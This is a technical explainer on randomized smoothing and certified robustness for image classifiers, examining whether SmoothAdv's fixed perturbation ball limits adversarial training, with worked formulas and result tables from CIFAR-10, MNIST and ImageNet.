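# Is a fixed perturbation ball too restrictive for adversarially training smoothed classifiers?

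## Smoothed classifiers, certified radii and adversarial training

Randomized smoothing makes an image classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a neural network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, it is guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the image below a certain size. Adversarial training can strengthen such a classifier. An algorithm searches near each training image for changes that cause mistakes, and the network learns from the altered images. The search usually stops at the same fixed distance from every image. SmoothMix, a 2021 paper that proposes a training method for smoothed classifiers, argues that this limit "may be too restrictive" because many images end up with guarantees that extend beyond it.

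### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A neural network can return the wrong class with high confidence even when the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers fooled spam filters this way in 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective method against neural networks. To use it, an attacker computes how each pixel affects the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss.

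Work on smoothed classifiers mostly measures the size of a perturbation with the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. A perturbation of L2 size 1.0 spread evenly over all of them changes each value by 1/√3072, or about 0.018, which is 4.6 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation of the same size could instead change a hundred values by about 25 steps each, or a single value by the full 255. An L2 distance means little without the size of the image, because on a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the same perturbation size spread evenly changes each value by only 0.66 of a step.

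The experiments use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually process at 224 by 224 pixels.

The obvious defence is to put adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did so with a fast one-step attack and lowered a network's test error on MNIST. The standard formulation came three years later, when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. For a network with weights θ and loss L, and with a limit ε on the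 L2 size of the perturbation δ, the problem is

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches the ball of points within distance ε of the image x for the one where the network performs worst. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from that worst point instead of from x, keeping the label y. The number ε is the training radius, and it is usually the same for every training image. Mądry and colleagues mostly used a different ball, which limits the change in each pixel value separately, but the scheme carries over to L2 unchanged.

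In practice, the search uses projected gradient descent. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this a handful of times. Whenever a step lands outside the ball, the algorithm moves the point back to the nearest point inside. This projection enforces the fixed ball. Without it, the search could continue outside the ball until it ran out of steps.

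Nobody can check whether the search finds the true maximum for a large network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the min-max objective as computationally intractable for modern networks, which is true of solving it exactly. Earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues were more encouraging about approximate solutions. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Repeating a gradient-based attack from new starting points therefore seems unlikely to do much better than running it once. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran, and their best MNIST network kept more than 89%.

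These results still cover only particular attacks. Many earlier defences looked sound until someone attacked them properly. NIST cites one group that got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that circumvented thirteen defences. It counts adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification of small networks as three classes of defence that have proved resilient, but notes that all three reduce accuracy and take more computing time.

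### From a vote over noise to a certified radius

Smoothing turns an ordinary network, the base classifier f, into a smoothed classifier g. Given an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) is added to each pixel value. The probability that f returns this class under the noise is the confidence, p_A.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 28, whereas the guarantees extend to distances of around 1. One can think of the noise as masking the adversary's small, carefully aimed change.

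Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for such classifiers, but loose ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the one that is still standard: the answer of g at x cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the certified radius. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and a confidence of 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. It would be about 0.64 at a confidence of 0.9 and about 1.55 at 0.999.

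*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the shortest derivation of the formula. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns the top class on a noisy copy of x. The derivation relies on the fact that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ for each unit of distance that x moves. The top class keeps its majority as long as p(x) stays above one half, or equivalently, as long as Φ⁻¹(p(x)) stays above zero. Since Φ⁻¹(p(x)) starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), x must move a distance of at least σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) before it reaches zero.

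To see why Φ⁻¹(p) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, suppose x moves in the direction of a unit vector u. Then p changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of Z·u, where Z is the noise in units of σ, Z·u measures how far the noise points along u, and draws on which f does not return the top class count as zero. For a given p, f returns the top class on a share p of the draws, so the average is largest when these are the draws with the largest Z·u, which lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to u. The average then equals the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is one divided by that height, so the heights cancel when the chain rule multiplies the two rates, leaving 1/σ.

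Cohen and colleagues derived the same radius using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests. Among all base classifiers with confidence p_A at x, the one with the lowest confidence at the shifted point x + δ again has a flat boundary, perpendicular to δ. Its confidence there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example above, the confidence of 0.99 could fall as low as about 0.91 under a perturbation of size 0.5, 0.63 under one of size 1.0, and 0.5 under one of size 1.16, where the class can lose its majority.

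Neither proof assumes anything about f, which may be a network of any size or design. Both cover more than two classes. The general formula is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and it reduces to the simpler one if all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of it usually goes there, so the simpler formula usually gives a radius almost as large.

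If the boundary between two classes is flat, the certificate is exact. Noise then pushes an image across the boundary less than half the time, so smoothing doesn't change any answers. An image at distance d from the boundary has confidence Φ(d/σ), and the formula gives a radius of d. A slightly longer perturbation straight towards the boundary changes the answer. So no one can prove a larger radius from the confidence alone, because the base classifier might have a flat boundary.

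Real networks have curved decision boundaries, so the certificate can understate their robustness. Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional case in which the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere, so no perturbation can change its answer, yet the certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes the robust radius, the true distance to the nearest point with a different answer, from the certified radius, a lower bound on it. An image with a certified radius of 1.16 has no adversarial example closer than that, but the certificate doesn't show how far away the nearest one is.

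### Certification by sampling

No formula gives p_A for a neural network, so one has to estimate it. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many the classifier assigns to that class, and computes a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability 99.9%. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius computed from the bound. Otherwise it abstains. The chance of certifying too large a radius for a given image is at most 0.001.

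For most images, sampling reduces the radius only slightly. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on the confidence is about 0.989, and at σ = 0.5 the radius shrinks by roughly 0.02.

Sampling reduces the measured radius much more at the top of the range. Suppose all 100,000 copies agree. The true confidence might be 1, but it might also be slightly lower, with the agreement partly due to luck. The procedure therefore uses the lowest confidence it cannot rule out, at which unanimous agreement has a probability of exactly 0.001. That confidence is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.8, so no image can receive a measured radius above 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is around it. The cap is 0.95 at σ = 0.25, 1.9 at σ = 0.5 and 3.8 at σ = 1. It rises very slowly with more samples. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous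 copies, and a radius of 5σ requires about 24 million.

Computing time would make it hard to use that many samples. On one graphics card of the time, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, so they certified only 500 images from ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a substitute that needs less computation, reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

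### Training on noise and measuring the result

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if the base classifier classifies noisy images accurately. A network trained only on clean images can't be expected to do this, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, noisy images lie so far from clean ones that the two sets hardly overlap. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy degrades sharply when training omits noise.

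The simplest remedy is Gaussian training, which adds fresh noise to each training image, keeps its label, and minimises the usual loss on the noisy copies, without any adversarial search. In Cohen and colleagues' justification, the ideal objective is the logarithm of the probability that f classifies a noisy copy correctly, but a count of right and wrong answers has no usable gradient. Replacing each hard answer with the network's class probabilities gives a softened objective that does have one, and the negative of the ordinary loss on noisy copies is a lower bound on it. Cohen and colleagues also found that training works best at the noise level used later for certification, and that too little noise in training seems to do more harm than too much.

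The same replacement produces the soft-smoothed classifier, which averages the network's class probabilities over the noise instead of counting its votes. This version has gradients, so an adversarial search can attack it during training, but certification still uses vote counts.

Researchers compare trained classifiers by their certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius above r. These are Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 after Gaussian training, in per cent, with the sampling cap added.

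| Noise level σ | Cap on radius | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.25 | Radius above 0.5 | Radius above 0.75 | Radius above 1.0 | Radius above 1.25 | Radius above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.8 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

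More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers certified accuracy at small ones, including plain accuracy, which is certified accuracy at radius 0. The first two rows drop abruptly to zero because of the cap. At σ = 0.25, a quarter of the images have certified radii above 0.75, but none can reach 1.0.

The usual single-number summary of such a row is the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. If one image has a radius of 1.16, another has a radius of 0.64 and a third is misclassified, their ACR is 0.60. The ACR also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which is a little over 0.5 for the row at σ = 0.5. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should drop the measure because it gives more weight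 to images that are already easy, but most results on training methods are reported as ACR.

The row at σ = 0.5 also shows how widely certified radii vary between images, which motivated SmoothMix. Before any adversarial training, about a third of the test images have no certified radius because the classifier gets them wrong or abstains, while 43% have a radius above 0.5 and 22% have one above 1.0. Salman and colleagues' SmoothAdv brought the min-max scheme to smoothed classifiers, using the same training radius for every image. If that radius is 0.5, then for images like those 43% the search begins in a region where the smoothed classifier provably makes no mistakes.

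## How SmoothAdv trains within a fixed ball

SmoothAdv searches for adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier and trains the base network on noisy copies of the points it finds. The search may miss the worst point in the ball, but this does not invalidate the final certificate, which Salman and colleagues compute by sampling, as after Gaussian training.

### The attack on the soft-smoothed classifier

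Because vote counts have no usable gradient, Salman and colleagues attack the soft-smoothed classifier, and report that this also finds good adversarial examples for the vote. They justify the substitution in an appendix by noting that the probabilities approach votes if one multiplies the network's raw scores by a growing factor before converting them to probabilities. The soft-smoothed classifier uses a factor of 1. A larger factor would bring the target closer to the vote but make the search harder, and they left open whether that would be worthwhile.

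Let F_y(x′ + δ) be the probability that the network gives the correct class y on a copy of the point x′ with noise δ. The attack looks for the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises

−log( average over δ of F_y(x′ + δ) ).

Cohen and colleagues had already tried a similar attack that takes the logarithm before averaging, and so maximises

average over δ of ( −log F_y(x′ + δ) ).

The SmoothAdv paper found it ineffective to attack the average of the noisy copies' losses, which takes the logarithm before averaging. To see why the order matters, suppose there are ten noisy copies. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.9 on nine copies and one in a million on the tenth. Another lowers it to 0.4 on all ten, with the other 0.6 going to a single wrong class. The second perturbation flips every vote, while the first flips only one. Taking the logarithm after averaging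 ranks them correctly, with a loss of 0.21 for the first and 0.92 for the second. Taking it before averaging ranks them wrongly, with 1.48 for the first and 0.92 for the second, because the one copy with a tiny probability dominates the average. An attack on that objective can therefore focus on a few copies that are already misclassified.

The average over all possible noise has no formula, so the attack estimates it from m noise samples δ₁, …, δₘ and differentiates

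−log( (1/m) Σ F_y(x′ + δᵢ) ).

The derivative is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss gradients on the m copies, with each copy weighted by its share of the correct-class probability summed over all copies. Copies that the network still classifies correctly therefore largely determine the search direction, and misclassified copies contribute little or nothing. The estimate is biased for small m because the logarithm of a sample average differs on average from the logarithm of the true average, but the bias shrinks as m grows. Salman and colleagues used 1 to 8 samples in training. When they attacked trained networks, using more samples made the attack stronger, up to about 128.

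They also tried an unbiased estimate that needs no gradient of the network. It multiplies each noise sample by the probability of the correct class on that noisy copy, averages the products and divides by σ². This works even on hard votes, but the resulting attack was weak, and they suspect the estimate's variance is too high. That seems likely, because with eight samples the estimate is a sum of eight random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, so it can hardly point along the true gradient.

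### One training step

For a training image x with label y, SmoothAdv works as follows:

1. Draw m samples of Gaussian noise at noise level σ.
2. Starting from x, take T steps of projected gradient descent on the estimated objective, within the ball of radius ε. Use the same m noise samples at every step.
3. Add those m samples to the final point x̂ and train the network on the resulting m images, all with the label y.

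Each step has length 2ε/T, so the steps add up to twice the training radius and the search can easily reach the edge of the ball. According to Salman and colleagues, reusing the noise helps stabilise the attack. It also means the network trains on the same copies the attack has just made difficult.

The training radius ε is zero in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), rises linearly over the first ten epochs and then stays constant. On CIFAR-10, it is constant for most of the 150 epochs. The gradual increase presumably lets the network learn something about the classes before the attack reaches full strength. At any point in training, though, ε is the same for every image.

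With T steps and m samples, the attack needs T × m gradient computations per image, and training needs another m. Ten steps and eight samples take 88, compared with one for Gaussian training. The least demanding setting on CIFAR-10, with two steps and one sample, takes three. Training on CIFAR-10 took between a few hours and a few days on one graphics card.

With a single noise sample (m = 1), SmoothAdv is ordinary adversarial training of the base network on noisy images. The average contains only one term, so it doesn't matter whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging. With the noise held fixed, moving x′ within distance ε of x is the same as moving the noisy image within distance ε of where it started.

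Salman and colleagues compared SmoothAdv with adversarial training of the base network. For the latter, they attacked the base network on clean images and trained on the results, either as they were or with noise added afterwards. They ran SmoothAdv with two attack steps and one noise sample, and tried the same noise levels and training radii for every method. SmoothAdv gave noticeably higher certified accuracy over all radii. Since it used only one noise sample, averaging over noise cannot explain its lead over the variant with added noise. The difference was that SmoothAdv adds the noise before the attack, whereas that variant attacks a clean image and then adds fresh noise.

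### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Salman and colleagues kept the architectures that Cohen and colleagues had used for Gaussian training, ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they varied the training radius (0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0), the noise level (0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0), the number of noise samples (1, 2, 4 and 8), the number of attack steps (2 to 10) and the attack (projected gradient descent or the DDN attack described below). The full grid has 640 combinations, and their appendix gives certified accuracies for more than 300. The ImageNet grid was much smaller, with one noise sample, one or two steps, three noise levels and training radii of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0.

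SmoothAdv's gains over Gaussian training were large for 2019. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0, and from 4% to 16% at radius 2.25. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. Later training methods have achieved higher scores.

On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies of the SmoothAdv networks exceeded the accuracy that the Gaussian-trained networks kept under attack. So the improvement can't come only from tighter certificates for equally fragile classifiers. The attack found adversarial examples against the Gaussian-trained networks at distances where the SmoothAdv networks provably had none.

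The headline numbers slightly overstate the method's advantage. Each is the best result from any network at that radius, and there were hundreds of SmoothAdv networks to choose from but only one Gaussian-trained network per noise level. Some of the gain also comes indirectly, from a lower noise level. At radius 1.25, the best Gaussian-trained network has σ = 1.0 and a plain accuracy of 47%. The best SmoothAdv network has a plain accuracy of 53%, which is consistent with the networks trained at σ = 0.5. Adversarial training seems to allow networks to reach this radius with less noise, which reduces the loss of plain accuracy.

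More data also helped, mostly at small radii. Pre-training on a shrunken version of ImageNet and adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 81% at radius 0.25, but left it at 29% at radius 1.5.

### What a larger training radius does

If a ball of radius ε is too small for some images, the obvious remedy is to increase ε. Salman and colleagues tested this by plotting, for each ε, the best certified accuracy over all noise levels, step counts and sample counts. As ε increased, certified accuracy fell at small certification radii and rose at large ones.

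The paper's plot mixes noise levels, so it doesn't show how much of the trade-off comes from ε alone. For a cleaner comparison, the table below gives the appendix's results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with two steps of projected gradient descent and one noise sample. Results are in per cent, except in the last column, which estimates the average certified radius from the area under each row's curve.

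| Training | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.25 | Above 1.5 | Above 1.75 | ACR, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 65 | 55 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 0.53 |
| ε = 0.25 | 64 | 56 | 46 | 38 | 30 | 23 | 15 | 10 | 0.63 |
| ε = 0.5 | 63 | 55 | 47 | 39 | 30 | 24 | 19 | 14 | 0.65 |
| ε = 1.0 | 57 | 52 | 46 | 41 | 33 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0.68 |
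| ε = 2.0 | 47 | 45 | 41 | 39 | 35 | 31 | 26 | 23 | 0.66 |

Training with a small ball (ε = 0.5) doubles certified accuracy at radius 1.5 compared with Gaussian training, and plain accuracy is only 2 points lower. Increasing ε from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers plain accuracy by another 16 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.75 by 9 points. The larger ball gives higher certified accuracy only at radii above about 0.75. The average certified radius barely changes, staying between 0.65 and 0.68, even though the network trained at ε = 2.0 misclassifies or abstains on more than half of the test images.

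I would put little weight on differences of 2 or 3 points. The Gaussian row differs by up to 2 points from Cohen and colleagues' results, and a few runs elsewhere in the grid seem to have failed completely. Their accuracy is 9% or 10% at every radius below the cap, about what a network would score on ten classes if it returned the same class for every image. The 16-point drop is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

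The largest useful ε depends on the noise level σ. At σ = 1.0, with the other settings unchanged, raising ε from 0.25 to 2.0 lowers plain accuracy by 9 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 2.25 by 6. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.75 rises from 39% to 45% as ε goes from 0.25 to 1.0, then falls to 42% at ε = 2.0. The network trained at ε = 2.0 is worse at every radius than the one trained at 1.0. At σ = 0.12, every increase in ε lowers both plain accuracy, from 82% to 54% in total, and certified accuracy at radius 0.25, from 69% to 49%.

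The same pattern holds on ImageNet. At σ = 0.25, raising ε from 0.5 to 4.0 lowers plain accuracy from 63% to 49% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 54% to 45%. Gaussian training beats the ε = 4.0 network on both measures, at 67% and 49%. Sampling caps the certified radius at 0.95 for this noise level, so the certificates could not have reflected robustness at a distance of 4.0.

This drawback plausibly arises because ε is the same for every image. The network must keep the label constant over the same distance for an image it can barely classify as for one it classifies with near certainty. For the barely classified image, a ball of radius 2.0 probably reaches well into the regions of other classes, and training there pulls the decision boundary in conflicting directions.

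The accuracy lost by training with a large ball also depends on the number of noise samples, m. At σ = 0.5 and ε = 2.0, again with two steps, going from one sample to eight raises plain accuracy from 47% to 57% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 35% to 38%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.75 falls only from 23% to 22%. When m is 1, the perturbation can be fitted to a single noisy copy, but when m is 8, the same perturbation has to work against all the copies at once, so it does less damage to each. The same ε therefore gives a weaker attack when m is larger, and some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from a large ball comes from attacking one copy at a time.

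In ordinary adversarial training, ε is usually the size of perturbation the network is meant to withstand. In SmoothAdv it is only a hyperparameter to tune, because the certified radius depends on the noise level and the confidence, not on ε. The network trained at ε = 0.25 has certified radii above 1.5, six times its training radius, on 15% of test images, while the one trained at ε = 2.0 cannot have a measured radius above 1.9 on any image. *SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) objects that a fixed ball may be too restrictive. Since the ball does not limit what one can certify, this objection must concern what the network learns, and a method that answers it has to do better than raising ε for all images together.

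### The variant that seeks the closest adversarial example

Half of the attack settings in SmoothAdv's grid already look for the closest point that the classifier gets wrong, rather than the worst point in a ball. The distance to that closest point varies from image to image. These settings use decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an attack from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018).

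Finding the closest adversarial example is harder than finding the worst point within a fixed distance, because projection can enforce a distance limit but not misclassification. Earlier attacks added the two goals together, weighted by a constant whose best value ranged from about 0.0005 to 32 across MNIST images. DDN avoids this constant by taking a step of set length along the loss gradient, then rescaling the whole perturbation to a chosen size. If the current point already fools the classifier, the size shrinks by 5%; otherwise it grows by 5%. The point therefore crosses back and forth over the decision boundary in ever smaller moves. On MNIST, 100 steps gave perturbations within 5% of the size of those a leading attack found with about 54,000 gradient computations.

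Rony and colleagues also used these examples to train ordinary networks adversarially, aiming to push the decision boundary away from each image. They still imposed a ball by pulling the closest adversarial example back to distance ε if it lay farther away, with ε set to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on MNIST. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 67.6% accuracy under attacks of L2 size up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for a published network by Mądry and colleagues. This is weak evidence on whether the closest point is a better training example than the worst one, because the two networks differed in design and Mądry and colleagues had mostly trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

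SmoothAdv's grid is a fairer comparison because both attacks used the same networks, noise levels and training radii. These results are percentages on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with ten steps and one noise sample. PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

| Training radius | Plain accuracy, PGD | Plain accuracy, DDN | Radius above 1.0, PGD | Radius above 1.0, DDN | Radius above 1.5, PGD | Radius above 1.5, DDN |
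|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.25 | 62 | 67 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 13 |
| ε = 0.5 | 63 | 65 | 31 | 29 | 19 | 17 |
| ε = 1.0 | 55 | 62 | 33 | 32 | 24 | 19 |
| ε = 2.0 | 49 | 64 | 35 | 29 | 26 | 16 |

(The appendix prints these numbers twice, with the names of the attacks swapped in one set of tables. The names here are the ones that agree with the separate experiment on ε.)

With DDN, a large training radius lowers plain accuracy only slightly, but it also does little to improve certified accuracy at large radii. The settings suggest that this is due to the limited range of perturbation sizes, rather than to varying distances protecting the difficult images. Salman and colleagues kept the original starting size of 1 and the 5% adjustment but ran at most ten steps, so the size can only range from about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) to about 1.63 (1.05¹⁰). A ball of radius 2.0 therefore never limits the perturbation,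 which would explain why the last two rows for DDN are so similar. A ball of radius 0.5 or less shortens every perturbation in that range to the same length, as a fixed ball would.

So we learn less from the DDN runs about training at a distance suited to each image than their design suggests. The distance could vary only within a narrow band around 1, and the search could not find an adversarial example for any image whose closest one lies beyond 1.63. In the DDN run at ε = 2.0, 11% of test images had a certified radius above 1.75. For images that robust, the smoothed classifier has no adversarial example within reach of a ten-step search.

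## What the ball can still teach about inputs certified beyond it

Jeong and colleagues argue that the fixed ball may be too restrictive, particularly for inputs that the smoothed classifier already certifies at radii larger than ε. They therefore want training that "allows more distant adversarial examples", although they acknowledge that such examples are fundamentally difficult to use with ordinary networks.

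The argument against a fixed ball assumes that many inputs have certified radii above ε, and that searching within ε of such an input yields little worth training on. Jeong and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing and don't count the affected inputs, but readers can count them from the results tables, and some datasets have many. The second assumption is weaker, because a search can find useful training points even when it finds none that the classifier gets wrong.

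### How many inputs have certified radii above the training radius

Jeong and colleagues compared their method with SmoothAdv networks trained at ε = 1.0. For these networks, the test images certified beyond the ball are those with a certified radius above 1.0. The table gives percentages of test images, and its last column shows Gaussian training for comparison.

| Dataset and noise level | Wrong or abstained | Correct, radius up to 1.0 | Radius above 1.0 | Radius above 1.0 after Gaussian training |
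|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.25 | 0.6 | 99.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| MNIST, σ = 1.0 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 26.6 | 73.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 34.7 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 49.2 | 22.3 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 46 | 11 | 43 | 37 |

So the premise holds for most of MNIST and about a third of CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures come from a sample of 500 images.

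The zeros at σ = 0.25 are due to the sampling cap, which limits the certified radius to 0.95 at this noise level. The MNIST network there has an average certified radius of 0.932, so nearly all the votes must have been unanimous or close to it. Many of these images would probably pass 1.0 with more noisy copies. The effect of more copies is harder to guess for CIFAR-10, where fewer than half of the images have a radius above 0.75.

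Most MNIST images reach a certified radius of 1.0 without any adversarial training (last column), so a ball of that size lies inside a typical image's certified region almost from the start of training.

The table covers test images after training, but the argument is about training images during training. The network is probably more confident on images it trained on, which would raise the counts, but early in training it is less confident on all images. The table is therefore only a rough guide to how often the search runs inside a certified region.

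### What the search can find inside a certified region

If the smoothed classifier labels an image correctly with a certified radius R larger than ε, the search provably cannot find an adversarial example in the usual sense.

SmoothAdv doesn't need a misclassified point, however. It trains on the point with the highest loss that the search finds, whether or not the answer changes there, and the loss can rise a long way before the answer changes. The inequality behind the certified radius limits this rise. At a distance d from the image, a confidence of p can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). Since R is σ Φ⁻¹(p), the confidence anywhere in the ball is at least

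Φ((R − ε)/σ),

and the loss is at most the negative logarithm of this number.

(The inequality assumes that every noisy copy counts. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual radius can be wrong for classifiers that discard some copies before the vote. In one of their examples the formula gives 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10.)

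Here is what the bound allows at σ = 0.5, for three images that all have certified radii above 1.0.

| Confidence | Certified radius | Loss at the image | Highest possible loss within 0.25 | Within 0.5 | Within 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.15 |
| 0.9999 | 1.86 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

For the first image, the confidence can fall from 0.99 to 0.63 at a distance of 1.0, which raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.47. At a distance of 0.25, the confidence can fall only to 0.97. A ball of radius 1.0 may therefore contain a useful training point for this image, while a ball of radius 0.25 adds very little to the image itself.

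How high the loss can get inside the ball depends on how far R exceeds ε, measured in units of σ. Once the gap reaches 2σ, the loss cannot exceed 0.023 anywhere in the ball. For the MNIST network at σ = 1.0, that requires a certified radius of 3.0. Only 12% of test images have a radius above 2.75, so at least 69% are certified beyond the ball, but by less than the 2σ that would leave the search almost nothing to find.

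Training on a point with a higher loss is useful because the network can reduce that loss by pushing the decision boundary back. In the simplest case, the boundary is flat, and an image with a certified radius of 1.16 lies exactly 1.16 from it. The worst point in a ball of radius 1.0 around the image lies only 0.16 from the boundary. The gradient for pushing the boundary back is about 22 times as strong at that point as at the image, and the image's certified radius grows by the same distance the boundary moves. With a ball of radius 0.25, the gradient at the worst point is only about 3 times as strong as at the image.

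Real attacks raise the loss of the soft-smoothed classifier rather than that of the vote. The same bound applies, because Salman and colleagues' lemma holds for the average of any function with values between 0 and 1, including the network's probability for the correct class. But the bound must start from the average probability, which can be much lower than the share of votes. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy and a single wrong class 0.4, the vote is unanimous and the measured radius is as large as sampling permits, but the loss is still 0.51. Training within any ball can then still reduce the loss substantially, although this may not improve a radius that is already at the cap.

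The MNIST results offer a more direct test. At σ = 1.0, Jeong and colleagues found that training at ε = 1.0 mainly helped images with certified radii above 1.0. If training within the ball did not help images certified beyond it, the gains should have been mainly below 1.0.

| Training, MNIST, σ = 1.0 | Plain accuracy | Radius above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 | Above 2.0 | Above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
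| Gaussian | 96.3 | 91.4 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 32.5 | 10.9 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 95.8 | 90.6 | 80.8 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 22.2 |

Nearly all the improvement is at radii beyond the ball. The share of images certified above 1.0 barely rose, so most of the images newly certified above 2.0 must already have been certified above 1.0. The gains at 2.0 and 2.5 are about 11 points, while the standard deviation across five training runs was at most 0.4 points. SmoothAdv also used four noisy copies of each image, which may account for some of the gain, but some of it very likely came from the search.

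Gaussian training is another case where the classifier keeps learning from images certified beyond the ball. It is SmoothAdv with ε = 0, so every image it certifies is certified beyond the ball. After the smoothed classifier gets an image right, the loss keeps falling as the confidence rises, and the certified radius grows with it. The noisy inputs also lie far outside any ball in these experiments, because ε only limits how far the centre of the noise can shift.

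The ball therefore still holds useful signal for an image certified beyond it, but it is restrictive in two ways. The signal fades as R grows past ε, and the search never reaches the points where the classifier is actually wrong, which ultimately limit the image's robustness. How much these restrictions matter depends on whether more distant points improve training, which the argument alone cannot settle.

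### Four distances that are easy to confuse

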